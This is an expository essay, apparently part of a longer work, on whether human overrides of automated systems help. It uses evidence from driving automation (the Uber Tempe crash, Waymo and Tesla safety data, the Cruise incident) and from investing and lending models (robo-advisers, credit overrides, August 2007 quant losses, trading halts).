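Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph. To stop comfortably, it should start braking about 98 feet away. If it doesn't, hard braking can still stop it in about 42 feet. The car covers the 56 feet in between in 1.3 seconds, and in that time the driver has to realize that the car has missed the sign and get her foot on the brake. She could give herself more time by braking before the car normally would, but then she would override it at nearly every stop sign, including those it would have handled correctly.

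### Why watching a good machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to human operators. Operators must watch for rare faults, a task people do badly, and handle the situations the designers could not automate. They also lose skill because the machine does the routine work that kept them in practice.

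Researchers call the resulting lapse in monitoring *automation complacency*. It has occurred in air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). People are worse at catching a system's failures when those failures are less frequent.

An average American driver covers roughly 12,000 miles a year. If her car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, she is reminded to watch it about twice a week, but at one mistake every 12,000 miles she is reminded only about once a year, and any given glance at her phone will almost certainly do no harm.

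Driver complacency can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and its drivers catch 95 percent of them, so they miss five. Engineers then cut the errors to ten. If drivers relax and catch only 40 percent, they miss six, and the car is slightly more dangerous than before. These catch rates are invented, but a carmaker would need to measure the real ones before claiming that better software had made a supervised car safer.

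### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the employee.

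| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, with the pedestrian ahead | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies a collision course and holds back from braking | Is looking down |
| 1 | Is still holding back | Looks up |
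| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control as the operator steers | Starts to turn the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The operator had been streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she had spent about a third of her time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash happened.

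The software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently without need. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

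According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, enough to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. Five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely looked at video from the camera that would have shown her distraction. She could respond to an alert, and had done so about 19 minutes before the crash, when she took control three seconds after a warning that the system was disengaging.

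Another automated system, the Volvo's factory emergency braking, might have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, the factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but an independent test with a crash dummy also found that the braking either avoided the collision or made it much milder.

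With automatic emergency braking, the human drives and software monitors for mistakes. This division suits both better because software can monitor without getting bored. According to Waymo, these systems roughly halve the number of crashes in which a car hits the one in front. Uber turned Volvo's emergency braking back on when it resumed testing. It also put a second person in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

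### What would have happened without the takeover

The most direct evidence on takeovers comes from test drivers. In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators in the driver's seat. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what the car would have done each time an operator switched off the automation.

They gave the driving software the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data and let it drive on in simulation for a few seconds. If the simulated car crossed another road user's path, a model of human reactions estimated whether that person would have braked or swerved in time.

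In 27 cases, the simulation ended in a contact that the operator had avoided. In two more, the operator had a collision that would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. The cars had 19 actual contacts with an operator on board and would have had 46 without the takeovers, so the takeovers prevented about 59 percent. Many of the 46 were trivial, such as a cyclist bumping into a stationary car. But of the eight events severe enough to set off an airbag, five were simulated.

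Other road users caused most of the dangerous situations. One night, a driver came towards a Waymo on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. In four cases, a driver tried to pass a Waymo on the right as it was turning right. The software followed the rules in these situations, but the operators did better because they reacted to other drivers breaking them.

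This is good evidence that takeovers by these operators prevented collisions, but weaker evidence that they did more good than harm overall. The totals don't separately count collisions that a takeover caused and the software would have avoided, as in the 2018 motorcycle crash. In more than 99.9 percent of the cases where operators switched off the automation, the simulation showed no contact, which implies at least 27,000 such cases. These can't all count as false overrides, because only a tiny fraction were related to safety.

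The simulations can also undercount or overcount crashes. A driver who stopped in time in the model might have been looking at a phone in real life, and one who crashed in the model might have swerved. Waymo built the model, but bias in favor of its software would have produced fewer simulated crashes.

Ordinary drivers would probably do worse than Waymo's operators. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them, enforced strict rules on phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Their only job was to watch. Schwall and colleagues warn against treating them as typical drivers. Uber's operator had a similar job and three weeks of training, but nobody checked whether she was watching the road.

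Twenty-seven avoided contacts in 6.1 million miles is one every 226,000 miles, a distance the average driver would take about 19 years to cover. Few people could stay alert that long between useful interventions, and the wait would be longer in a more reliable car.

These results are for software from 2019. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo used such simulations to estimate how its cars would do without operators before it sent them out alone. Waymo's researchers have since reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence about replacing human drivers, not about whether a human should be able to take over from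 the software.

### The record without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. That is about three of these serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate.

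The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison of robotaxis and human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of 977 incidents between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report even minor contacts, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted doubtful cases as ones where the person would have called, which raised the robotaxis' total.

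| | Waymo's own comparison | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any injury | Serious enough to report to police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

The IIHS comparison is based on 64 Waymo crashes, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 75 percent. Three people judged the incidents from short and often redacted descriptions, which makes an exact figure unreliable, but they would have had to misjudge a great many incidents to erase a gap that large. The mileage figures still come from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to publish them.

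Waymo's measured safety advantage depends as much on the human benchmark as on the cars' own record. Waymo reports that its cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles. The cars' rates were similar in the two cities (0.67 and 0.86 per million miles), but Waymo estimates the human rate at 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. For police-reportable crashes, IIHS found a gap of just 35 percent in San Francisco. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be the reason.

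Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis spend most of their time. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they make Waymo compare better with human drivers. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. IIHS used neither adjustment, covered a wider urban area, and put the human injury rate around San Francisco at 1.27. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 47 percent lower, even though it includes injuries too slight for most people to report.

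The comparisons have other limits. Robotaxis often travel empty, and in the IIHS data nearly half of the Waymos in police-reportable crashes had no occupants who could be injured. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and neither includes much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The cars are also newer than most, but in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

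Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to show whether they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had only two or three, the difference could easily be luck.

Waymo's figures also leave out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a stalled robotaxi makes two other drivers swerve into each other, or delays an ambulance, the harm doesn't count. Remote staff also helped the cars, so the record doesn't show machines working entirely alone.

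A further objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the human rate includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues point out that it measures how people drive, not how well they could. The percentages therefore overstate how much a sober, careful driver would gain from a robotaxi. But she can't assume she would drive as well as usual if she took over without warning after half an hour as a passenger.

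If Waymo let passengers steer its taxis, and those passengers prevented half of the serious crashes, there would be about one and a half fewer crashes in 271 million miles. But if passengers also drove just 3 percent of the miles themselves, at the average human crash rate, they would cause about 1.6 extra serious crashes, which would cancel the benefit. The estimate rests on only three crashes, but it shows how few serious crashes there are for passengers to prevent.

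### Cars that still need a driver

There is much less good evidence on supervised automation. Tesla claims that cars using its FSD software have about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead disputes the company's methods and counts 950 crashes with airbags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance between January and September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. More people may be using the system, so the increase alone does not show that it got worse. The crash rate would have stayed the same if miles driven had grown by the same factor, but Motorhead argues that they grew by less.

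FSD can look safer than it is because of where people use it. City streets accounted for 42 percent of FSD miles in Tesla's October report. Suppose every car, with or without automation, has 0.2 airbag crashes per million miles on highways and 1.0 in cities. Cars using FSD would then have an overall rate of 0.54. If other drivers drove 70 percent of their miles in cities, their rate would be 0.76. FSD would appear to prevent 29 percent of crashes even though it prevented none. A fair comparison needs the same kinds of road, cars of similar age and the same definition of a crash.

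Even a fair comparison would not separate the software's performance from the driver's. If a driver stops her car from running a red light, the trip counts as safe. A supervised system can therefore have an excellent crash rate and still be unfit to drive alone. Its crash rate can also be poor even though the software has improved, because drivers have stopped paying attention.

Some drivers do stop paying attention when the car is driving itself. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation helped cause two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in federal records, though much of the detail was redacted. These cases show that a human in the driver's seat doesn't always prevent a fatal crash, but they can't show how many crashes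 other drivers prevented.

The most useful study would compare cars running the same software with and without a safety driver. Of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes that IIHS found, 25 happened under human supervision. But Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for supervised driving. Even with both rates, a simple comparison could mislead, because companies tend to put safety drivers in the cars they trust least.

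Tesla's robotaxis have the same problem. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reports that the service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. Tesla later launched a driverless service using the Cybercab, which had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether eight is a lot. Some of the crashes may also have been minor, since IIHS judged that 78 percent of the robotaxi incidents it examined were too minor for most people to report. Neither set of crashes can show whether the observers in Austin made the cars safer.

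Federal crash reports offer little evidence on whether human takeover makes driving safer. A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, but the database does not record whether the person or the automation was driving at impact. A driver who grabbed the wheel and caused a crash can therefore look the same in the data as one who did nothing. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to record who was driving at impact, along with the miles driven under each kind of supervision.

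### Stopping without taking over

People who want some control over a driverless car can have it without a steering wheel. Several narrower powers require less of them than steering does, and each suits a different kind of problem.

| Power | What the person has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Drive, often within a second or two | The driver isn't watching, or does the wrong thing |
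| Passenger's stop request | Press a button | The car stops too late or in a bad place |
| Remote assistance | Answer the car's question | No staff are free, or the connection fails |
| Remote driving | Steer and brake from a distance | The picture or the commands arrive late |

When a passenger presses the stop button, the car usually chooses where to stop. That is sensible when she feels ill or the car is heading for the wrong address. It's less useful against an imminent collision, because she has no more time to notice the danger than a driver would, and the car may take several seconds to find somewhere to pull over.

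A driverless car can stop safely without a human, but only if its software correctly identifies what is safe. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not detected her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

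Pulling over is right after most minor collisions, since a car standing in traffic may cause another one. In this case it was terrible because a woman was under the car, a reason almost any bystander would have understood. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, her presence was a rare fact that made the usual rule wrong. Cruise recalled its cars to change how they respond after a collision, and ended its driverless service that month.

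A human could have prevented the dragging only by acting in the short time after the car first stopped and before it moved again. A driver might have done so if she had realized where the pedestrian was. A remote assistant would probably have been too slow unless the car was already waiting for a response. If the car had been designed to stay stopped after any collision with a person until somebody had checked around it, nobody would have needed to react quickly.

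Remote assistance works best on problems of that kind, where the car has stopped and can wait. A person can explain a police officer's gesture or suggest a way around a fallen tree. Waymo says an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. The arrangement reached its limit during the San Francisco power cut, when too many cars needed an answer at once.

Remote driving gives the human more control but brings back the difficulties of a takeover, because the person has to understand the scene through cameras and react in time despite a delay in the connection. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, writes that Tesla has filed a report of at least one crash that falls into the category of a remote operator collision. One crash is little evidence of how often remote drivers make things worse. The federal data that IIHS used cannot show this either, because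 they group remote driving with remote assistance.

The Cruise crash also complicates the design of a stop button. A passenger who realizes that someone is under the car needs it to freeze at once, but one whose car is crossing a railway line needs it to keep going until it's clear of the tracks. If one button serves both purposes, the car must work out which response she wants, and if there are two, she has to pick the right one in a panic.

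## Whether overriding a model improves investment results

It should be easier to tell whether overrides help in investing than in driving, because investors can check an override against later prices. But people who argue about it often confuse three different decisions. A client can refuse a robo-adviser's recommended trades, or sell everything and leave. A fund manager can cancel or change trades generated by the fund's model. An investor can also choose between a systematic fund and a discretionary one, but that choice doesn't override anything.

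Evidence about one of these decisions doesn't settle the others. Even if clients tend to sell in a panic, a manager with a research staff may be right to cancel a trade. If she improves on her model, that won't help a client who leaves at the worst moment. Even if discretionary funds earn as much as systematic ones, overrides could be harmful, because many discretionary managers have no model to override.

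### Clients who can refuse a robo-adviser's advice

Robo-advice seems to help most when the client's own portfolio was poor. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied an Indian brokerage's tool that designed a portfolio around each client's holdings and preferences. Clients who had owned fewer than five stocks diversified more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned higher returns. Clients who had owned more than ten traded more often than before, but their average performance did not change.

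The clients chose whether to use the tool, and those who did were more active and had more money than those who didn't. Some may have adopted it just as they decided to sort out their finances, so they might have improved anyway. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) found similar gains at a large American robo-adviser. Its new clients, who had managed their own money, moved into index funds (which hold a whole market), paid lower fees and earned more for the risk they took.

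An algorithm can produce these gains without forecasting prices. A client who rejects its advice may therefore lose very little by buying a different cheap index fund, but gives up most of the benefit by going back to three favourite stocks.

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning participants to groups. They invited 1,000 people in the UK to a ten-week investing experiment, and nearly 80 percent took part. Each participant started with £50 in an artificial market. Some invested alone, others received recommendations from an algorithm tailored to their risk tolerance, and for the rest the algorithm traded automatically unless they overruled it.

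Everyone who had the algorithm was equally free to ignore it. But in the final round, 25 percent of those who only received recommendations had all their money in cash, compared with 0.4 percent of those whose algorithm traded by default and 38 percent of people investing alone. Lambrecht and colleagues calculate that the default was worth almost £7.50 per person compared with investing alone, after adjusting for each person's dislike of risk.

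The researchers had designed the market and knew the best portfolio for each person, so the algorithm was right by construction. The experiment therefore can't show whether people should follow a real model. It does suggest that many people who don't take good advice simply fail to act on it, rather than rejecting it. If the advice is the default, people who do nothing will follow it.

Real savers may lose little by keeping the power to refuse a robo-adviser's changes. Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, followed employees in French company savings plans. A robo-adviser proposed a portfolio and emailed them whenever their holdings drifted too far from it, but they had to approve any changes. Employees who signed up earned about 2 percentage points a year more than those who looked into the service and then declined. Automatic rebalancing would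 have earned them only another 0.025 points, or roughly €9 a year on the average account of about €35,000.

The average does not show how results differed between investors and between markets. Employees were less likely to follow the robo-adviser in the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, when it would mostly have told them to buy more shares. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager that supplied the data, and a finding that refusing the advice costs investors little suits a firm that sells this kind of service.

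Clients who reject advice may still change their portfolios. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pensions, identified overconfident investors, who wrongly thought their own portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one. They changed their portfolios about as much as everyone else, but moved less directly towards the recommendation. On a measure of this directness, overconfident investors who made changes averaged 0.54 and others 0.69. A robo-adviser that assumed every client who traded after its advice had followed it would therefore overestimate how many had.

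### Leaving after a loss and returning late

Suppose a client has $100,000 in a systematic strategy that loses 20 percent. She sells at $80,000 and holds cash. While she waits, the strategy gains 15 percent. She then buys back in, and it gains another 10 percent. She ends with $88,000, but she would have had $101,200 if she had stayed invested, so leaving cost her $13,200.

If the strategy had instead lost another 15 percent while she was out, she would still have ended with $88,000. Staying would have left her with $74,800, so leaving would have saved her the same $13,200. If both outcomes are equally likely and cash pays nothing, leaving makes no difference to her average result before taxes and trading costs. The 20 percent loss is a reason to leave only if it helps her predict later returns, for example because she has learned that the model contains a serious mistake.

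According to Fortune (2024), the investment firm Morningstar found that many investors sold as markets fell in 2020 and missed the rise that followed. Their returns were about 2 percentage points lower than those of the funds they invested in.

Morningstar estimates this gap every year. In *Mind the Gap 2026*, Ptak (2026) calculated that the average dollar in American funds earned 8.7 percent a year in the ten years to the end of 2025, while the funds themselves earned 9.9 percent. For funds that hold US shares, the figures were 12.8 and 13.3 percent. The gaps reflect when people put money in and took it out, but Ptak warns against treating them as proof that investors are foolish.

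A saver can earn a lower return than her fund without making a mistake. Suppose a fund gains 20 percent one year and 5 percent the next. A saver invests $1,000 at the start and another $1,000 from her wages a year later. The fund has returned 12.2 percent a year, but she has earned 10 percent a year because she didn't yet have the second $1,000 to invest during the better year.

Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds’ Returns*, tried to isolate the harm from bad timing. In the sample for which Morningstar's previous report had found a gap of 1.2 points a year, they estimated that bad timing cost investors only 0.10 points, or $100 a year on $100,000 instead of $1,200. One of the researchers, Riley (2026), points out in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* that people who buy after good years would have a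 gap even if all returns were random and their timing therefore did not affect their wealth.

The lower figure is the better estimate of what investors as a group lose by mistiming, because it excludes gains they had no chance to earn. Some investors could still lose heavily by selling in a panic if others' well-timed trades offset those losses in the group total. Both estimates also cover funds of every kind, so neither measures what abandoning a particular model would cost a client.

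### One formula and two kinds of account

The American fund manager Joel Greenblatt made a more direct comparison between clients who followed a formula and clients who could depart from it. His firm used the formula to rank shares, favouring good companies at low prices. Clients with self-managed accounts chose shares from the top of the list and decided when to trade. Clients with managed accounts let the firm buy and sell from the same list on a fixed schedule.

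Greenblatt (2012), in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market*, reported that the managed accounts gained 84.1 percent after expenses over two years, while the self-managed accounts gained 59.4 percent. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 62.7 percent. According to Greenblatt, the self-managing clients avoided companies with well-known problems, and many of those companies became the biggest winners. Many clients also sold shares after a bad period without replacing them. The best-performing self-managed account belonged to a client who bought shares from the list at the start and never traded again.

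Holding cash could explain the whole gap. A client who put 71 percent of her money into the managed portfolio and kept the rest in cash would also have gained about 59.4 percent, without choosing any bad shares. Holding cash reduced returns in those two years because shares were rising strongly after the financial crisis, but it would have helped in a long fall.

Greenblatt ran the firm, and clients chose their own type of account. More than 90 percent chose a managed one, so the others may have been unusually keen to trade. The formula may also deserve less credit than the comparison with the S&P 500 suggests. LeCompte, who writes for the research site CXO Advisory, found that from May 2009 to June 2011 the managed accounts did not materially beat two index funds, one for smaller companies and one that held large companies in equal amounts. Clients who managed their own accounts may have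 missed out more on a general rise in such shares than on any insight in the formula.

### Lenders who could adjust an AI model

Fund managers' overrides are harder to study than clients', because funds seldom publish the trades their managers cancel. Lenders face a similar decision when they consider overriding a credit model, and researchers have tested such overrides in a field experiment.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sold goods on credit. All used the same AI model, which scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering the limit, and told them to use it to add their expertise and private information. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13 percent more at the companies with the slider than at the others.

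The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies on social media. Some lenders' notes contained facts that no credit model would have had, such as one customer's promise to pay eventually because the lender had given it generous terms from the start.

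The slider made late payment worse among customers that several lenders were competing for. However, orders grew much more at the companies with sliders, so some lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The model predicted only whether customers would pay, so an override that leads to more late payment can still make the lender more money.

Two months is too short to tell whether the more generous limits led to serious losses later. Lenders without the slider could also depart from the model, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that sold the model.

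In another randomised test, people did worse than an algorithm when they decided in its place. *Rise of the Machines: The Impact of Automated Underwriting* reports that the algorithm's car loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate than loans that went through the usual human process. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. Costello's lenders, by contrast, started from the model's recommendation, and many had dealt directly with the customer.

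A person's knowledge seems to matter in other lending too. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when they used more soft information (knowledge that is hard to put in a database). They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Encouraging people to question the AI's recommendations may also help. In a field experiment reported in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate decisions when they were encouraged to do so.

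German bankers did not measurably improve on an AI model when they had no information beyond what it used. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave 27 bankers the same seven facts about each loan that the model used, along with its risk estimate. The bankers then decided whether to recommend the loan as an investment. Their recommendations differed from the model's in 30 percent of cases and were 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's overall. With so few bankers, the true difference could be anything from 8 points worse to 2 points better.

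Customers were more likely to follow the advice if they thought a banker had worked with the AI. When the recommendation and risk rating were identical, their final decisions matched the advice 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent if they thought it came from the AI alone. Giving a person the final say can therefore benefit clients by persuading them to follow good advice, even if that person doesn't improve it, but it would also make them more likely to follow bad advice.

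These results support overrides by fund managers less strongly than overrides by lenders. A supplier may learn something from a customer that nobody else knows, but a fund manager's news, like the report about the grounded airline, is usually public.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many systematic equity funds suddenly lost a lot of money, even though the overall stock market rose on the first two days of their losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and betting against shares that had done well. Like many real funds, the simulated fund borrowed heavily, holding $8 of positions for each $1 of its own money.

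| Day | Return | Value of $100 invested on Monday night |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | −4.6% | $95.40 |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −11.3% | $84.60 |
| Thursday, August 9 | −11.4% | $74.90 |
| Friday, August 10 | +23.7% | $92.60 |

Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large fund had to close its positions in a hurry. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against. As those funds lost money, some reached their loss limits and closed positions too, which made the losses worse. Prices moved back once the pressure eased.

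A manager who closed every position on Thursday night kept $74.90 of each $100, while one who held them had $92.60 a day later. According to Zuckerman's history of Renaissance Technologies, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the firm's founder, Jim Simons, cut positions that week although some colleagues wanted to trust the model. That decision is hard to reconcile with the firm's reputed rule of never overriding the computer.

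Cutting positions looks like a mistake now, but on Thursday night managers couldn't see who was selling or how much they had left to sell. The losses could have come from another fund's hurried selling, or from a model that had stopped working because too many funds were using the same idea. Managers should hold on in the first case and get out in the second.

Suppose a manager thought that Friday would bring either the 23.7 percent gain that actually came or another 11.4 percent loss. Holding on was the better bet if she thought the gain had at least a one-in-three chance. But if another loss would have made her lenders demand their money back, forcing her to sell everything at very low prices, she could reasonably have cut her positions even if she thought a recovery was likely. The right decision depended on how much her fund had borrowed and whether the model still worked.

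Human judgement was also not to blame for all the selling. A fund that sold because it had reached a preset loss limit was following a rule, and an algorithm could have done the same.

### Systematic and discretionary funds

Harvey and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge fund from June 1996 to December 2014. They looked separately at equity funds, which trade shares, and macro funds, which bet on broad movements in things like currencies and interest rates. The returns below are yearly averages after fees, minus what cash would have earned.

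| Fund type | Return | Return after adjustment | Adjusted return per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.1% | 1.2% | 0.25 |

The adjustment removes returns that came from well-known sources, such as a general rise in shares or bonds. It nearly eliminates the lead of discretionary equity funds, which had earned more mostly because they were more exposed to the stock market. Systematic macro funds kept a lead of 3.3 percentage points, but their adjusted returns were about twice as volatile. The last column divides each adjusted return by its volatility, and by this measure systematic funds are slightly ahead in both categories. Harvey and colleagues conclude that the two approaches performed similarly.

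The researchers' ties to Man Group gave them a commercial interest in defending systematic funds, and some of their choices favor systematic macro funds. For example, the adjustment adds 3.2 points a year to these funds' returns because the funds tended to do well when markets moved sharply. The researchers didn't subtract what the funds earned from following price trends, reasoning that this method was not well known in 1996. Subtracting it would probably have reduced the funds' lead.

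The choice of fund mattered more than the choice of type. Within each type, a fund that beat three-quarters of its peers earned 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points a year more than one that trailed three-quarters of them. The comparison between types can't show whether overrides helped, because the descriptions used to sort the funds don't include how often managers overruled a model.

Models have improved a lot since 2014, but newer records are too short to replace this comparison. Even the 3.3-point lead of systematic macro funds over 18 and a half years could have been luck. At the same average size and volatility, the lead would have had to last about 27 years in total to pass the usual statistical test.

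A fund run by newer AI is even harder to judge because its record is so short. In July 2024 the hedge fund firm Bridgewater started a fund that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions. If such a fund's lead over its rivals varies by about 10 points from year to year, its average over two years could be 14 points above or below its true long-run lead.

Shorter contests are even less informative. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts, with nobody approving the trades. After a little over two weeks, two models had made money and four had lost money, one of them more than 60 percent of its stake. Results like these mainly reflect how large the models' bets were. To learn whether a human override would have helped, Nof1 would have needed to run the same models with a person who could refuse their trades.

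### Halts, limits and logs

Managers and clients can have limited power to override a model. Exchanges and trading firms use several kinds of limited override, some of them automatic.

On May 6, 2010, American share indexes that were already down for the day fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, examined this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A large investor was using an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts that follow the value of an index. The algorithm matched its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price. When other traders began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, volume jumped and the algorithm sold faster.

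At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds, without anyone having to decide what the futures were worth. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. But the pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling, some to a penny.

A trading pause helps when buyers need time to respond, but it can't restore a price that has fallen for a good reason. It can also make people sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading when the market fell 5 percent and ended trading for the day when it fell 7 percent. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The regulator then suspended the rule.

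American exchanges now pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again if it falls 13 percent, unless the fall comes near the end of the day. They close for the day if it falls 20 percent. They also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range. Brokers must automatically block orders above a preset size or value before they reach an exchange. The SEC first enforced this rule against Knight Capital.

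EU rules also require trading firms to have a *kill switch*, which cancels all their outstanding orders at once. A firm's system must shut off an algorithm that has repeated itself a set number of times, and the algorithm stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. If a limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to place, staff can override the limit only for that trade and only in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must check the decision, and a designated person must authorise it.

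These controls deal with runaway orders and sudden falls. They don't help a manager who thinks a properly working model is making a bad trade. A fund could let her change the model's positions by a limited amount, much as participants in forecasting experiments could adjust a model's forecasts by a few points. If she could have cut positions by at most a fifth that Thursday night in 2007, she would have missed less than 5 percentage points of Friday's 23.7 percent gain. If the losses had continued at Thursday's rate, she would have saved only a little over 2 points. A limit reduces the harm from bad overrides and the benefit from good ones in the same proportion, so it makes most sense for managers who have not yet proved their skill.

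A fund can use a log of overrides to test whether a manager has that skill, provided it decides beforehand when to score each one. Otherwise, a manager who chooses the date afterward can make almost any override look good. Suppose she had closed every position on Wednesday night. She would have looked right by Thursday night, having avoided an 11.4 percent loss, but wrong by Friday night, because holding on would have gained 9.5 percent over the two days.

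Few clients will ever override a model often enough for their overrides to be scored, so they need a different approach. A robo-adviser could ask a client who wants to sell everything to confirm the order a few days later. Banning overrides would be harder to justify, since employees in the French savings plans lost only about €9 a year on average by keeping control. A ban could also drive clients away. In an experiment reported in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) found that investors were more willing to adopt a trading algorithm they could override.

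More explanation may not be a good substitute for a waiting period. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) tested graphical explanations with real clients of a French robo-adviser and found no sign that the explanations made clients more willing to accept its recommended level of risk.

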